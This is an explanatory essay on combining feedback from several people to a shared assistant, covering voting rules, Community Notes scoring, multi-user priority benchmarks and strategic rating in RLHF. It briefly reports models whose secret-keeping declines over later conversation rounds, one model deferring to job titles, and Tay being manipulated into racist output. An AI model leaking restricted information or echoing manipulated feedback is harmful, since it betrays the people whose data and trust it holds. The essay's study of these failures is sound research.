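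One way around this is to check whether each person's feedback is consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators by whether they give the same judgement at another time, under another wording and with the replies in another order. Annotators who fail these checks add noise, but one who passes and still disagrees with the others has a different preference, which a developer shouldn't treat as an error to correct. Such checks would be tiresome for colleagues in a live channel, though the assistant could spot when someone has praised and rejected the same kind of notice within a week.

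Small samples would make the estimates unreliable in any case. A colleague with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of getting no more than five out of ten test questions right, which would give them a weight of zero or below.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, finds trustworthy agreement differently. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. In an approach researchers call bridging, X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other support it.

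The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

A helpful rating is 1 and an unhelpful one is 0. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the user's leniency. The model infers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the positions of the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints, from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for everyone's leniency and viewpoint. The program shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below.

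Fitting the model means making its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty on μ, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and *i*ₙ rises only for approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

Suppose μ is 0.5, nobody is unusually lenient, and the raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the first camp rates a note helpful and the second doesn't, the model can set *f*ₙ to 0.5 and *i*ₙ to 0. It then predicts 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second, which matches their ratings. The note's score stays near zero even if the first camp has eight of the ten raters. If both camps rate the note helpful, no value of *f*ₙ can raise both predictions, so *i*ₙ has to rise toward 0.5.

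In a December 2021 survey, Twitter users who saw notes picked by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes picked by a supermajority of raters. Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. A second survey put the effect at about 26%, which is still a good result for a method that never checks notes against the facts.

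*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses the formula, with the same penalties and thresholds. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta initially based its program on X's algorithm and counts only contributors who have already rated a minimum number of notes.

### Why five people can't supply enough ratings

A channel of five people can't meet such a requirement for long histories and many raters. With *m* replies, the formula has 11 + 2*m* unknown numbers: one general tendency, a leniency and a viewpoint for each person, and a helpfulness and a viewpoint for each reply. If each reply gets two reactions, the channel produces 2*m* ratings, which is always 11 fewer than the unknowns, however long the colleagues keep talking. The penalties would still let the fit produce an answer, but they would determine much of it.

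Birdwatch had thousands of raters but only ten ratings per note on average, and Wojcik and colleagues call the estimates "noisy and under-determined". They dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten. Later they also dropped raters who disagreed too often with the provisional results. This filter and a similar check on note writers together removed about half of the raters.

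Goyal and colleagues show that a note's score takes many ratings to stabilize. They fitted the model to 45 million ratings, kept its estimates for each rater, and then scored new notes from small samples of ratings. The correlation with the notes' eventual scores was roughly 0.6 with 10 ratings and about 0.96 with 160. A reply in a five-person channel can get at most five ratings, from people about whom the model has much less data.

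One proposal weights each rater by how closely their ratings track the quality of notes after the effect of viewpoint is removed. It reached the same accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Even with a large amount of data, the weights stayed moderate, and the middle 98% of raters had between about half and one and a half times the standard influence. A rater's measured quality was also unstable when they had few ratings. Quality measured on two random halves of the same person's ratings correlated at 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for people with at least 500.

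Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights on the ground that Community Notes gathers information rather than holding a vote. That defense works for the launch date, but giving Ruth half a vote on the tone of an apology would need some other justification.

A small group can still use the idea without the formula. If Ruth and Ingrid usually disagree about notices but both like a draft, that is better evidence that it will suit everyone than agreement between Ruth and Omar, who tend to want the same thing. A developer could also use data from many teams to learn a scale of viewpoints, then place a new team's members on it, but the model would treat them all as neutral until they had rated a fair number of replies.

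### Whose wishes come first

Once the date is settled, the five colleagues still want different notices. Suppose Ruth asked for the notice and Ingrid is the most senior. Lena will spend the following week answering customers' emails about it, and Omar's mistake caused the delay.

If everyone's feedback has equal weight, Z, the full explanation, wins 3 to 2. The main attraction of equal weight is that nobody has to prove or judge whether one person's wishes matter more than a colleague's. This matters because all five must live with the result and keep working together. The rule is hardest to defend when the result mainly affects one person. If the notice goes out under Lena's name, four colleagues who will never hear from a customer can outvote her on words she has to defend.

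Weighting by stake would protect Lena. It fits the common view that people should have more say over what affects them more, and it stops a majority from putting a heavy burden on one member to save itself a little trouble. It makes most sense for votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which don't record how strongly people feel. If Lena has already scored a reply 1 out of 10 because of the week it would give her, multiplying that score by her stake counts her stake twice.

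Omar is the difficult case for weighting feedback by stake. The full explanation would tell customers about his mistake, so he may have more to lose than anyone, and the rule could let him block it. Most people would give some weight to his embarrassment but very little to his wish to hide the cause. Someone therefore has to decide which stakes are legitimate before weighting them. People also tend to overstate their own stakes.

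Ruth could argue that her feedback should count for more because she asked for the notice. She knows what it is for and when it is good enough, and anyone who wants something else can make a separate request. Giving her priority would also produce cleaner training data, because a colleague's complaint that changes the task would no longer count as a fault in the reply. In a shared channel, though, this rule gives priority to whoever posts first. It works worst when the reply is about a dispute and the person asking is a party to it. If Ruth asks for a summary of her argument with Paul, she shouldn't get to approve the version that favors her.

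One advantage of rank is that the organization has already settled it. If Ingrid answers to the company for the launch, she can reasonably overrule others about the notice, and her decision ends the argument quickly. But the most senior person is often not the one responsible. A vice-president who drops into the channel and dislikes the font outranks the designer whose job is to choose it. Rank also doesn't help when a junior colleague objects that a sentence is untrue, since that is again a question of fact.

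These claims weaken as the feedback affects more people. Ruth's request is a strong reason to let her shape the next reply, but a weak reason to let her set a standing rule for the channel. Neither her request nor Ingrid's seniority is a reason to train the assistant to write short or long notices for people at other companies, who never agreed to either woman's authority. In training, it seems natural to start by weighting everyone's feedback equally on matters of taste and giving more weight to reliable participants on matters of fact.

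### Can models follow an order of priority?

A rule about priority is useful only if the assistant can apply it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated users. In the first, a model received requests from two to ten people, each with an authority level from 1 (an intern) to 9 or 10 (a chief executive). It had to choose which requests to follow and then carry them out. In the second, it had to keep information such as a salary database from users who weren't allowed to see it. In the third, it had to arrange a meeting among people with different schedules.

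Most models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted:

| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Some of this fall probably has nothing to do with conflict, because the conflict set seems to contain harder requests. When the team gave four models one user's requests at a time, three of them did worse on requests from the conflict set than on requests from the other set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 66.5% on the conflict set and 87.3% on the other. Removing the other users raised accuracy for two of the models, left it about the same for GPT-5.2 and lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

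The meeting task gives clearer evidence that several people are harder to serve than one. When a single organizer passed on everyone's constraints, the same four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often than when they dealt with each person directly. In the task with restricted information, Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This suggests that an assistant that respects a boundary early in a conversation may not keep doing so.

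The team fixed the order of priority in advance and left general preference aggregation to future work. They prompted the model to side with the higher authority level and scored whether it did. The score therefore measures compliance with the hierarchy, not whether the hierarchy was a good one. Yang and colleagues warn that "encoding seniority alone" could reinforce existing inequalities of power. They recommend that authority come from an explicit policy that others can inspect, based on who owns the task, who has delegated it and who has consented. They also recommend that users be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

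One of their tests suggests why the policy needs to be explicit. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it was relying partly on titles. An assistant with that habit could keep deferring to the vice-president about the font even after someone told it that the designer decides.

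### When two members keep reversing each other

Claude Tag, the shared assistant in Slack, already gives custom instructions priority over a channel's memory, according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag*. Anyone in the channel can save, read and correct that memory, which isn't organized by person. An Owner, the top administrative role, can write custom instructions for a channel, a workspace or the whole organization. Channel members who belong to the organization can also write them for their own channel, unless an admin has restricted editing.

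The rule ranks the layers and treats everyone within a layer equally. The person who started a task has no special standing, because anyone in the channel can redirect it.

Suppose that on Monday Ruth tells Claude to remember that customer notices should be two sentences long. On Tuesday Ingrid sees this and tells Claude to replace it with a rule that notices always explain the cause. On Wednesday Ruth changes it back. The rules don't require either woman to get the other's agreement. Each change also affects the notices that Omar, Paul and Lena request, so whether they get a short or long one would depend on the day they ask.

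Equal access doesn't produce equal influence here. If Ruth checks the entry at random times about once a day, Ingrid does so about once a week, and each restores her own version whenever she finds the other's, Ruth's rule will be in force about seven-eighths of the time. Her advantage comes from checking more often, not from her stake, her knowledge or how many colleagues agree with her.

Ruth could try to win by putting her rule in the Channel instructions field, where it would override anything in memory. But Ingrid can normally edit that field too, so the dispute would continue there. It might also become more confusing. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* explains that a change to the field applies to new sessions, so threads already under way could keep following the old rule.

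An admin could end the dispute by restricting who can edit the instructions, but that would settle it by rank, and the admin may know nothing about customer notices. It would be simpler for the assistant to notice the second reversal, keep the current entry for now, and tell the channel that Ruth and Ingrid have asked for opposite rules. They may find they were thinking of different cases, and agree on two sentences for a delay of a few days and an explanation for anything longer. If they can't agree, the entry could record both views, and the assistant could ask each time.

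### People the reply affects who aren't there

The customers have at least as much at stake in the launch notice as anyone in the channel, but none of them can react to it. Giving some participants more weight can't make up for the customers' missing feedback. Suppose the product has a fault, and all five colleagues prefer a notice that blames the delay on "routine scheduling". Borda count, the Schulze method and the sum of the scores would all rank that notice above an honest one, because each method ranks one option above another when everyone prefers it.

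At a minimum, participants' approval shouldn't justify serious wrongs against people who are absent from the conversation. An assistant shouldn't give customers a false date or publish a colleague's medical details because the draft got five heart reactions in the channel. Protections against such wrongs belong among the limits on what the assistant may do at all. The formula that Yang and colleagues use can include these limits because it excludes forbidden actions before adding up anyone's satisfaction.

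Even when no serious wrong is at stake, the customers' wishes should have some influence on a message written for them. The assistant could predict how they would react, but a customer who isn't in the channel can't correct a bad prediction. Colleagues can also claim to speak for customers when they are describing their own taste. For example, Ruth might say that customers hate long emails, while Ingrid might say that they deserve the truth.

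Part of this disagreement is factual, because it depends on whether customers who received earlier notices wrote back to ask what had happened. Lena answers their emails, so she probably knows. Her feedback on that question deserves extra weight as evidence, even if her preference about the notice counts the same as everyone else's. The assistant could also check past customer replies, if it has access to them.

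Training raises the same issue on a larger scale. Five colleagues can reasonably teach the assistant how they like their notices written, but they have no standing to decide how candid it should be with other companies' customers. A developer could show a sample of the resulting replies to people who receive such messages, and refuse to train on feedback that rewards misleading them.

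## Rating strategically, and rules that resist it

Every aggregation rule described so far relies on people reporting what they really think. But a participant who knows that reactions affect what the assistant writes may engage in strategic rating, which means giving feedback that differs from their real judgement in order to get the reply they want.

Strategic rating differs from honest error and vandalism, though all three can leave the same thumbs-down in the records. A colleague who gives a notice a thumbs-down because they misremember the launch date believes what they report. A vandal wants to spoil the assistant or amuse people, and doesn't much care which reply wins. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Reliability weights can reduce the effect of errors, and a developer can discard a vandal's feedback. A strategic rater may be well informed and usually honest, so the developer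 has to change what people can gain by misreporting.

### Moving a rival to the bottom

When the five colleagues rank the launch notices honestly, Borda count puts Reply X, the short apology, ahead of Reply Z, the full explanation, by 7 wins to 6. Ingrid, Paul and Lena all want Z and rank X second. Suppose Ingrid and Paul pretend to like X least:

| Participants | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
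|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Ingrid, Paul | Z, X, Y | Z, Y, X |
| Lena | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y |

Z still has 6 wins, but X drops to 5 and Y rises to 4, so Z comes first. If Ingrid had done this alone, X and Z would have tied at 6. Ruth and Omar can't use the same tactic against Z, because they already rank X first and Z last. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century naval officer who gave the rule its name, reportedly answered this complaint by saying he had meant his scheme only for honest men.

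It isn't obvious that Ingrid and Paul did any harm, since most of the group prefers Z to either alternative. The damage is clearer when everyone tries the same trick. Take three people and four replies, where D is a bad draft that nobody wants:

| Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, D, B, C |
| B, C, A, D | B, D, C, A |
| C, A, B, D | C, D, A, B |

Honest rankings give A, B and C six wins each and D none. Any one of the three participants could break the tie for their favorite by moving D up to second place, which pushes both rivals down. If all three do this, D gets six wins and the others get four each, so the group ends up with the reply everyone likes least.

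Rules based on majority votes are harder to manipulate in the launch notice example, because Z wins the honest vote and nothing Ruth and Omar could report would change that. But these rules can be manipulated in other cases. In the nine-voter example used earlier for the Schulze method, four people rank the replies A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A wins, which is the last choice of the group of three. If those three report C, B, A instead, C beats each rival by 5 to 4, and they get their second choice.

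### Exaggerating on a scale

Scores are even easier to exaggerate. Suppose three people rate how long they want the assistant's replies to be, from 0 to 10, and their real wishes are 2, 5 and 7. The assistant uses the average, which is 4.67 if everyone answers honestly. If the third person says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.67, which is closer to the 7 that person wanted.

To bring the average of *n* reports exactly to a target *t*, a person has to report

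$$n\,t - (\text{sum of the other reports})$$

For the third person this is 3 × 7 − 7, or 14, which is above the top of the scale, so their best option is to say 10. The first person can respond with 0, which brings the average back to 5. Neither has gained much, but a developer who reads 0, 5 and 10 would think the group was far more divided than it is.

The median, the middle report, stays at 5 if the third person reports any number above 5. Reporting less than 5 could only lower the result, moving it further from what they want. The same reasoning applies to the first person, and the second already has the result they want. Nobody can gain by misreporting, so the rule is strategyproof.

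This depends on each person having one ideal point and liking the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. An even-sized group also needs a rule for handling its two middle reports. If four people want 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the assistant averages the middle two, the result is 5. The person who wants 6 can then say 8 and move the result to 6. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids this.

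A strategic rater can shift the average more in a small group than in a large one. On a ten-point scale, one of five people can move it by up to 2 points, while one of 10,000 can move it by at most 0.001.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that the problem isn't peculiar to Borda count or averages. Their theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings into a single winner without using chance. It has two conditions:

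- At least three different replies can win under the rule.
- People may hold any ranking of the replies.

If nobody can gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favorite always wins. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of feedback, so asking for scores or written messages instead of rankings doesn't avoid the result.

With only two replies, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the reply you like less can never help you. The assistant could also draw one participant at random and send that person's favorite, which for the launch notice would mean X with a 40% chance and Z with a 60% chance. No one would have a reason to lie about their favorite, but this method would never choose a compromise that everyone ranks second. Adding chance doesn't help much more than this. Gibbard showed in 1978 that, apart from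 technical exceptions, every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that consider only two fixed options and rules that let one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

The theorem guarantees that in some situation a participant can gain by lying, but not that such situations are common or that participants would recognize one.

The median is exempt because it doesn't meet the second condition. On a single scale where everyone has one ideal point, people can't hold every possible ranking. For example, someone who most wants a length of 2 can't also prefer 10 to 5. The launch notices fit a scale like this, from least to most detailed, and the middle person's ideal is Z. Even if Ruth and Omar pretended to want Y, the median would still be Z. Under this rule, Ingrid and Paul would have got the notice they wanted without lying.

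### Most replies don't lie on one line

Length is unusual because it is a single quantity. A reply can also be more or less warm, detailed, formal or cautious, and people may disagree about each of these separately. Even on one scale, a person's preferences can have two peaks. Paul might accept either a bare date or a full account, but dislike a vague half-explanation.

A developer could take the median rating for each quality separately. This remains strategyproof if what a person wants on one quality doesn't depend on the others, but it often does. Ruth might want an apology only if the notice also admits a mistake. Her best answer about apologies then depends on how she expects the vote on admitting a mistake to go.

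Taking the median for each topic separately can also give a result that nobody likes. Suppose three people rate from 0 to 10 how much space a notice should give to an apology, the cause and compensation. Each person wants 9 for a different topic and 0 for the other two. Every median is 0, so the notice contains none of them. Giving each topic a 3 would be closer to what each person wants, at a straight-line distance of about 7.3 instead of 9.

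### What one strategic rater can do to training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in preference training. In its model, each of *k* people judges a fixed set of comparisons. Training estimates how much weight each person puts on a list of known qualities, then chooses the behavior that gives the group the most satisfaction. People can answer as if they had different weights.

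One of their examples fits a disagreement about notices. Suppose Paul cares only about detail and Ruth only about warmth:

| | Detail | Warmth | Paul's real score | Ruth's score | Honest total | Paul's false score | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reply | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With honest feedback, training selects the first reply. If Paul answers as though he disliked warmth as much as he likes detail, training selects the second, and his real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that nearly the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the least satisfied group. If Paul pretends to dislike the first reply, he appears to be the least satisfied.

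In their most extreme case, one person exaggerates a preference for a quality that nobody cares about, and the group loses almost all the satisfaction it could have had. In a simplified version, four colleagues each value one reply at 1 and another at 0, while a fifth values them at 0 and 0.01. If the scale goes up to 5, the fifth can outweigh everyone else by claiming that the second reply is worth 5, for a real gain of 0.01.

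The liar succeeds in this example only because the four honest people use a small part of the scale. If each person's scores had to run from 0 to 1, the first reply would win by 4 to 1. Rescaling limits what one liar can do, but it also makes mild preferences count as much as strong ones.

Full protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof training method for *k* people can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, or Gibbard's later theorem if the method uses chance.

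In a bad case for strategyproof methods, each of five colleagues has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all five value a compromise at 0.99. Sending the compromise gives an average value of 0.99, while sending any one person's favorite gives about 0.2. A strategyproof method can't reliably find the compromise, because a method that did would give people a reason to understate how much they liked it. Few real groups have preferences this extreme, but a shared second choice is common enough that a developer shouldn't want a rule that ignores it.

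### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose settling for a method under which lying can gain people only a little. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in its first step:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's comparisons, which gives an estimate of the weight that person puts on each quality.
2. Work out a range of weights that would also be consistent with that person's answers.
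3. For each quality, take the median weight across the group, and do this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Choose the behavior whose worst result over all these medians is best.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve, and the pessimism in the last step guards against behavior that looks good only because the data is thin. With high probability, the most that person *i* can gain by misreporting is roughly

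$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the number of qualities, *n* is the number of comparisons each person judges, *C* is a constant, and κᵢ is larger when person *i*'s comparisons cover the assistant's possible behavior poorly. Quadrupling *n* would halve the limit. The comparisons have to cover everything the assistant might do, not just the best behavior, because a liar could push the assistant in any direction.

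The guarantee also requires that the assistant can combine any amount of one quality with any amount of another. Replies don't allow this; for instance, a reply can't be both as detailed and as brief as possible, because a full explanation takes more words than a bare date.

When that condition holds and the weights are known exactly, the method pushes each quality as far as possible in the direction most people want, which amounts to a majority vote on each quality. Suppose four people put a weight of 0.1 on formality and one puts −1. The median is 0.1, so the assistant becomes as formal as it can, even though this makes the group as a whole worse off.

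This also affects the claim that the method approaches the best possible result as the group grows. The claim relies on the median getting close to the average in large groups, which is reasonable when people's tastes are spread evenly around the average. But with the same four-to-one split on formality, the median would stay at 0.1 and the average at −0.12 however large the group became.

For five colleagues, the guarantee about the group's satisfaction is weak, because one part of the possible loss grows with √(*d*/*k*) and more comparisons from the same five people don't reduce it. A chat also wouldn't supply the comparisons the method needs. The underlying idea is still useful for a small team that wants to set one or two qualities, such as length or formality. The assistant can ask everyone for a number and use the median.

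### Charging people for their influence

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for their effect on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. Training maximizes the groups' total satisfaction, weighted by size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

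Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that it can always do so, whatever the other groups report, if it likes some replies better than others and sees at least a little value in every reply. The simplest misreport is to give its least favorite reply an even lower score, which makes the trained model less likely to write it.

Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool of auction theory. With *W*₋ᵢ for the total satisfaction of everyone except group *i*, minus the drift penalty, that group pays

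$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with everyone})$$

This is the amount by which the group's participation makes the others worse off.

The earlier example shows why it works, if we ignore the drift penalty and treat each point as worth a dollar to the person who gives it. Nadia, Tom and Yusuf gave Reply A 9, 9 and 1, and Reply B 8, 6 and 4, so A wins by 19 to 18. If Yusuf claimed that A was worth 0 to him and B was worth 10, B would win by 24 to 18, and he would really gain $3. But Nadia and Tom would get only 14 points from B instead of 18 from A, so Yusuf would owe $4 and lose a dollar by lying.

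Honest people may have to pay too. Tom gave his real opinion, but without him B would have won, and Nadia and Yusuf would have had 12 points between them instead of 10, so he owes $2.

Sun and colleagues tested their method with Meta's Llama 2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, the groups disagreed about how to summarize Reddit posts. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 each, or 7 and 3. A group could lie by overstating its size or by reporting its own reward model with part of the other group's subtracted. Both lies made the resulting model better for the group that told them, but with payments, honesty was the best strategy in every case tested.

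The first result is more informative than the second. The team chose the winning model from a fixed set of blends instead of training a new one for every report, and in that setting the arithmetic of the payment formula makes honesty the best strategy. The groups were also simulated with reward models, so the tests don't show whether people would come up with these lies or understand the payments.

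Payments make little sense for ordinary chat feedback. People would have to put a price on the tone of a notice, and a colleague with more money could afford more influence. Charging for a thumbs-down would also stop most people from giving one. Calculating the charges exactly takes one extra training run for each group, so five participants would need six runs instead of one. To reduce this work, Sun and colleagues suggest reusing saved versions of the model, which gives up the strict guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative payments.

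Small groups can also collude. If Yusuf and a friend both wildly exaggerated their support for B, B would still win with either one's ratings removed, so neither would owe anything.

The idea is more plausible in the setting Sun and colleagues describe, where departments already share a training bill and could divide it this way. Within a team, a weekly allowance of points could replace money. Someone who spent most of their points on the font would have few left for the launch notice. This would discourage people from calling everything urgent, but it isn't strictly strategyproof, because leftover points have no value outside the chat.

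### Making dishonest feedback costly

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person and has to infer the person's goals from their actions. With one person, the two share the same goal, so the person has every reason to be clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people and points out that each has a reason to mislead the machine about what they want.

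They tested this on a small grid with two simulated people, who each showed the machine a route. The second person did best by showing the route they really preferred when the two people's goals overlapped, but by showing a misleading one when the goals conflicted. So the same person might give honest feedback alongside one colleague and exaggerate alongside another.

In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a person can quickly work out the best misleading route. As with the average reply length, the person multiplies their own target by the number of people, subtracts what the others have shown, and chooses the route that comes closest to the result.

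Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to people in their own right. With *a* for what a person does and *g*(*a*) for what the machine does as a result, the person chooses *a* to maximize

$$\beta\, R(a) + R(g(a))$$

*R* is the person's real satisfaction, and β measures how much the action's direct consequences matter compared with the machine's response. A click that only influences the machine has a β of 0. If β is high enough, a person who acts against their own wishes loses more from the action itself than they could gain from the machine's response.

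Even a moderate β discourages strategic voting. Suppose three people each vote for one of three replies, and the assistant breaks ties at random. Ruth values the replies at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and she expects the other two votes to go to her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she does better to vote for her second choice and get 0.4. Now suppose each voter also has to use the reply they voted for, with a β of 1. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Ruth, and a vote for her second choice is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better to vote honestly. Across all possible values, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

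In a chat, it is easy to give a heart or thumb insincerely. An insincere correction can backfire if the assistant acts on it at once. If Paul asks for ten paragraphs in the hope of getting five, he may get ten and have to edit them. A developer who worries about exaggeration therefore has a reason to trust corrections more than ratings when people had to live with the results of those corrections.

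The protection weakens when the same feedback has lasting effects. Fickinger and colleagues note that the direct consequences matter less the more often the machine will act on what it has learned. Paul might put up with one overlong notice if it taught the assistant to explain every future delay.

### Misstating an opinion to the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine predicts how each member of a group would rank draft statements, then holds an election using those predictions. Members can misrepresent their views when they write an opinion, rank the statements or write a critique.

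Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to scores partly to avoid rewarding exaggeration. Rankings do limit exaggeration, because no one can put a statement lower than last. But Ingrid and Paul still gained by putting a statement last under Borda count, and the nine-voter example shows that voters can also gain from false rankings under the Schulze method, the rule the machine uses.

The written opinion is harder to protect from exaggeration. Suppose Ingrid would accept a short notice but writes that anything less than a full explanation would be dishonest. The reward model may then predict that she would rank every short draft near the bottom. The writer model also receives her opinion, so more of the drafts may contain a full explanation. Her exaggeration can affect both the drafts and the predicted votes, and no property of the voting rule prevents this.

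Participants could also use critiques strategically. In the *Science* experiments, the minority's influence on the statement grew after the critique round. That is good when the objections are sincere, but someone could also gain influence by exaggerating a minor complaint.

Tessler and colleagues say in the *Science* paper that people must be prepared to contribute in good faith. They also note that some people in ordinary discussions adopt extreme views to gain more influence, so the machine didn't create the problem. In their later paper, they add that the system's complexity makes the effects of misreporting hard to predict, but that some people may learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for more research and for red teaming, in which testers try to break a system.

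The developers also suggest that the assistant show people its predictions so that they can correct mistakes. This could make this learning easier, because a strategic participant can reword an opinion and watch the predicted ranking change. The display would still be worth having in most teams, because wrong guesses are probably more common than deliberate lies. An assistant could reduce the risk by showing each person only the prediction about them and hiding the predicted election result until everyone has finished.

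### Do people actually do this?

None of the papers on strategic training or assistance games observed real people misreporting. They use proofs, simulated people and reward models to show that people could benefit from lying, but this doesn't establish that anyone would do so.

Laboratory elections provide better evidence. In experiments where voters knew one another's preferences, people generally departed from honest voting, and over repeated rounds they settled into a stable pattern where no one could gain by changing only their own vote. The political scientist Anna Bassi later found more strategic voting under plurality, where each person votes for one option, than under Borda count. This is a little surprising, because false rankings can easily change a Borda result. A likely explanation is that strategic voting is easier to figure out under plurality, where people only have to abandon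 a favorite that can't win. Under Borda count, they have to work out which rival to rank lower and which option they can safely rank higher.

The best-known case involving a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. This was mostly vandalism, but Fickinger and colleagues also see some strategy in it. The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and got more of it by sending unusually extreme messages. The paper adds that the problem wouldn't have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That is probably too confident, though people do have more to lose by misbehaving under their own names at work.

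Fear of retaliation can also make ratings insincere. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and either could answer a bad rating with another. This kept some people from complaining, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Colleagues who rate an assistant aren't rating one another directly, but if Paul gives a thumbs-down to a notice that Ruth asked for, it may feel like a judgement of Ruth, and she may remember it when he asks for one.

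These cases suggest that people will misreport when they care about the result and can see how to change it. Those conditions hold only occasionally in a work channel. Most replies aren't worth lying about, and colleagues who feel strongly can say so.

### Names, repeated contact and knowledge of the rule

Strategic rating requires information about how the others will rate. Ingrid and Paul's trick worked because they knew that X was the main rival and that Y had little support. Suppose Ruth and Omar's honest ranking had been Y, X, Z. If everyone had ranked honestly, Z would have won with 6 wins, ahead of X with 5. But if Ingrid, Paul and Lena had all moved X to the bottom as a precaution, Y, their last choice, would have won with 7 wins to Z's 6.

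Visible reactions remove this risk for whoever goes last. A participant who has already seen two hearts and a thumbs-down can work out what it would take to change the outcome. Collecting feedback privately and revealing it all at once would make this harder. It would also reduce the pressure to copy earlier reactions, a separate problem because people can conform without trying to influence the outcome.

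Keeping the aggregation rule secret would be a poor defense against strategic rating. People who use an assistant every day will notice what their feedback does, and they have a fair claim to know how the rule treats their opinions. If the rule works only while nobody understands it, the first person to figure it out also gains an advantage over the others.

Repeated contact can both encourage and discourage strategic rating. People have time to learn which exaggerations work, and they can trade favors, as when Omar supports Ingrid's long notice and she supports his short summary the following week. That trade may be harmless to the two of them but unfair to Lena. But colleagues also depend on one another's trust. If someone calls every draft unacceptable, others will soon stop taking the objection seriously, and the assistant could notice the same pattern in that person's ratings.

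Visible names strengthen this restraint, because Paul would have to defend an absurd rating to his colleagues. They also make retaliation possible and honest criticism more awkward. One compromise is to show the names only to the assistant. This removes some of the social pressure but also the embarrassment that discourages exaggeration, so it suits a rule that leaves little to gain by exaggerating, such as a median for length or a majority vote between two drafts.

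The temptation to exaggerate also depends on what the feedback changes. One colleague's exaggeration has almost no effect on a general model trained on millions of ratings, where only an organized campaign would be likely to matter. But it could decide the next reply, a rule in the channel's shared memory, or the behavior of a model trained for one team.

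## Keeping each person's feedback separate

Voting rules, welfare functions and reliability weights all produce one verdict for the group. Some researchers think it is a mistake to merge people's feedback into a single score at all.

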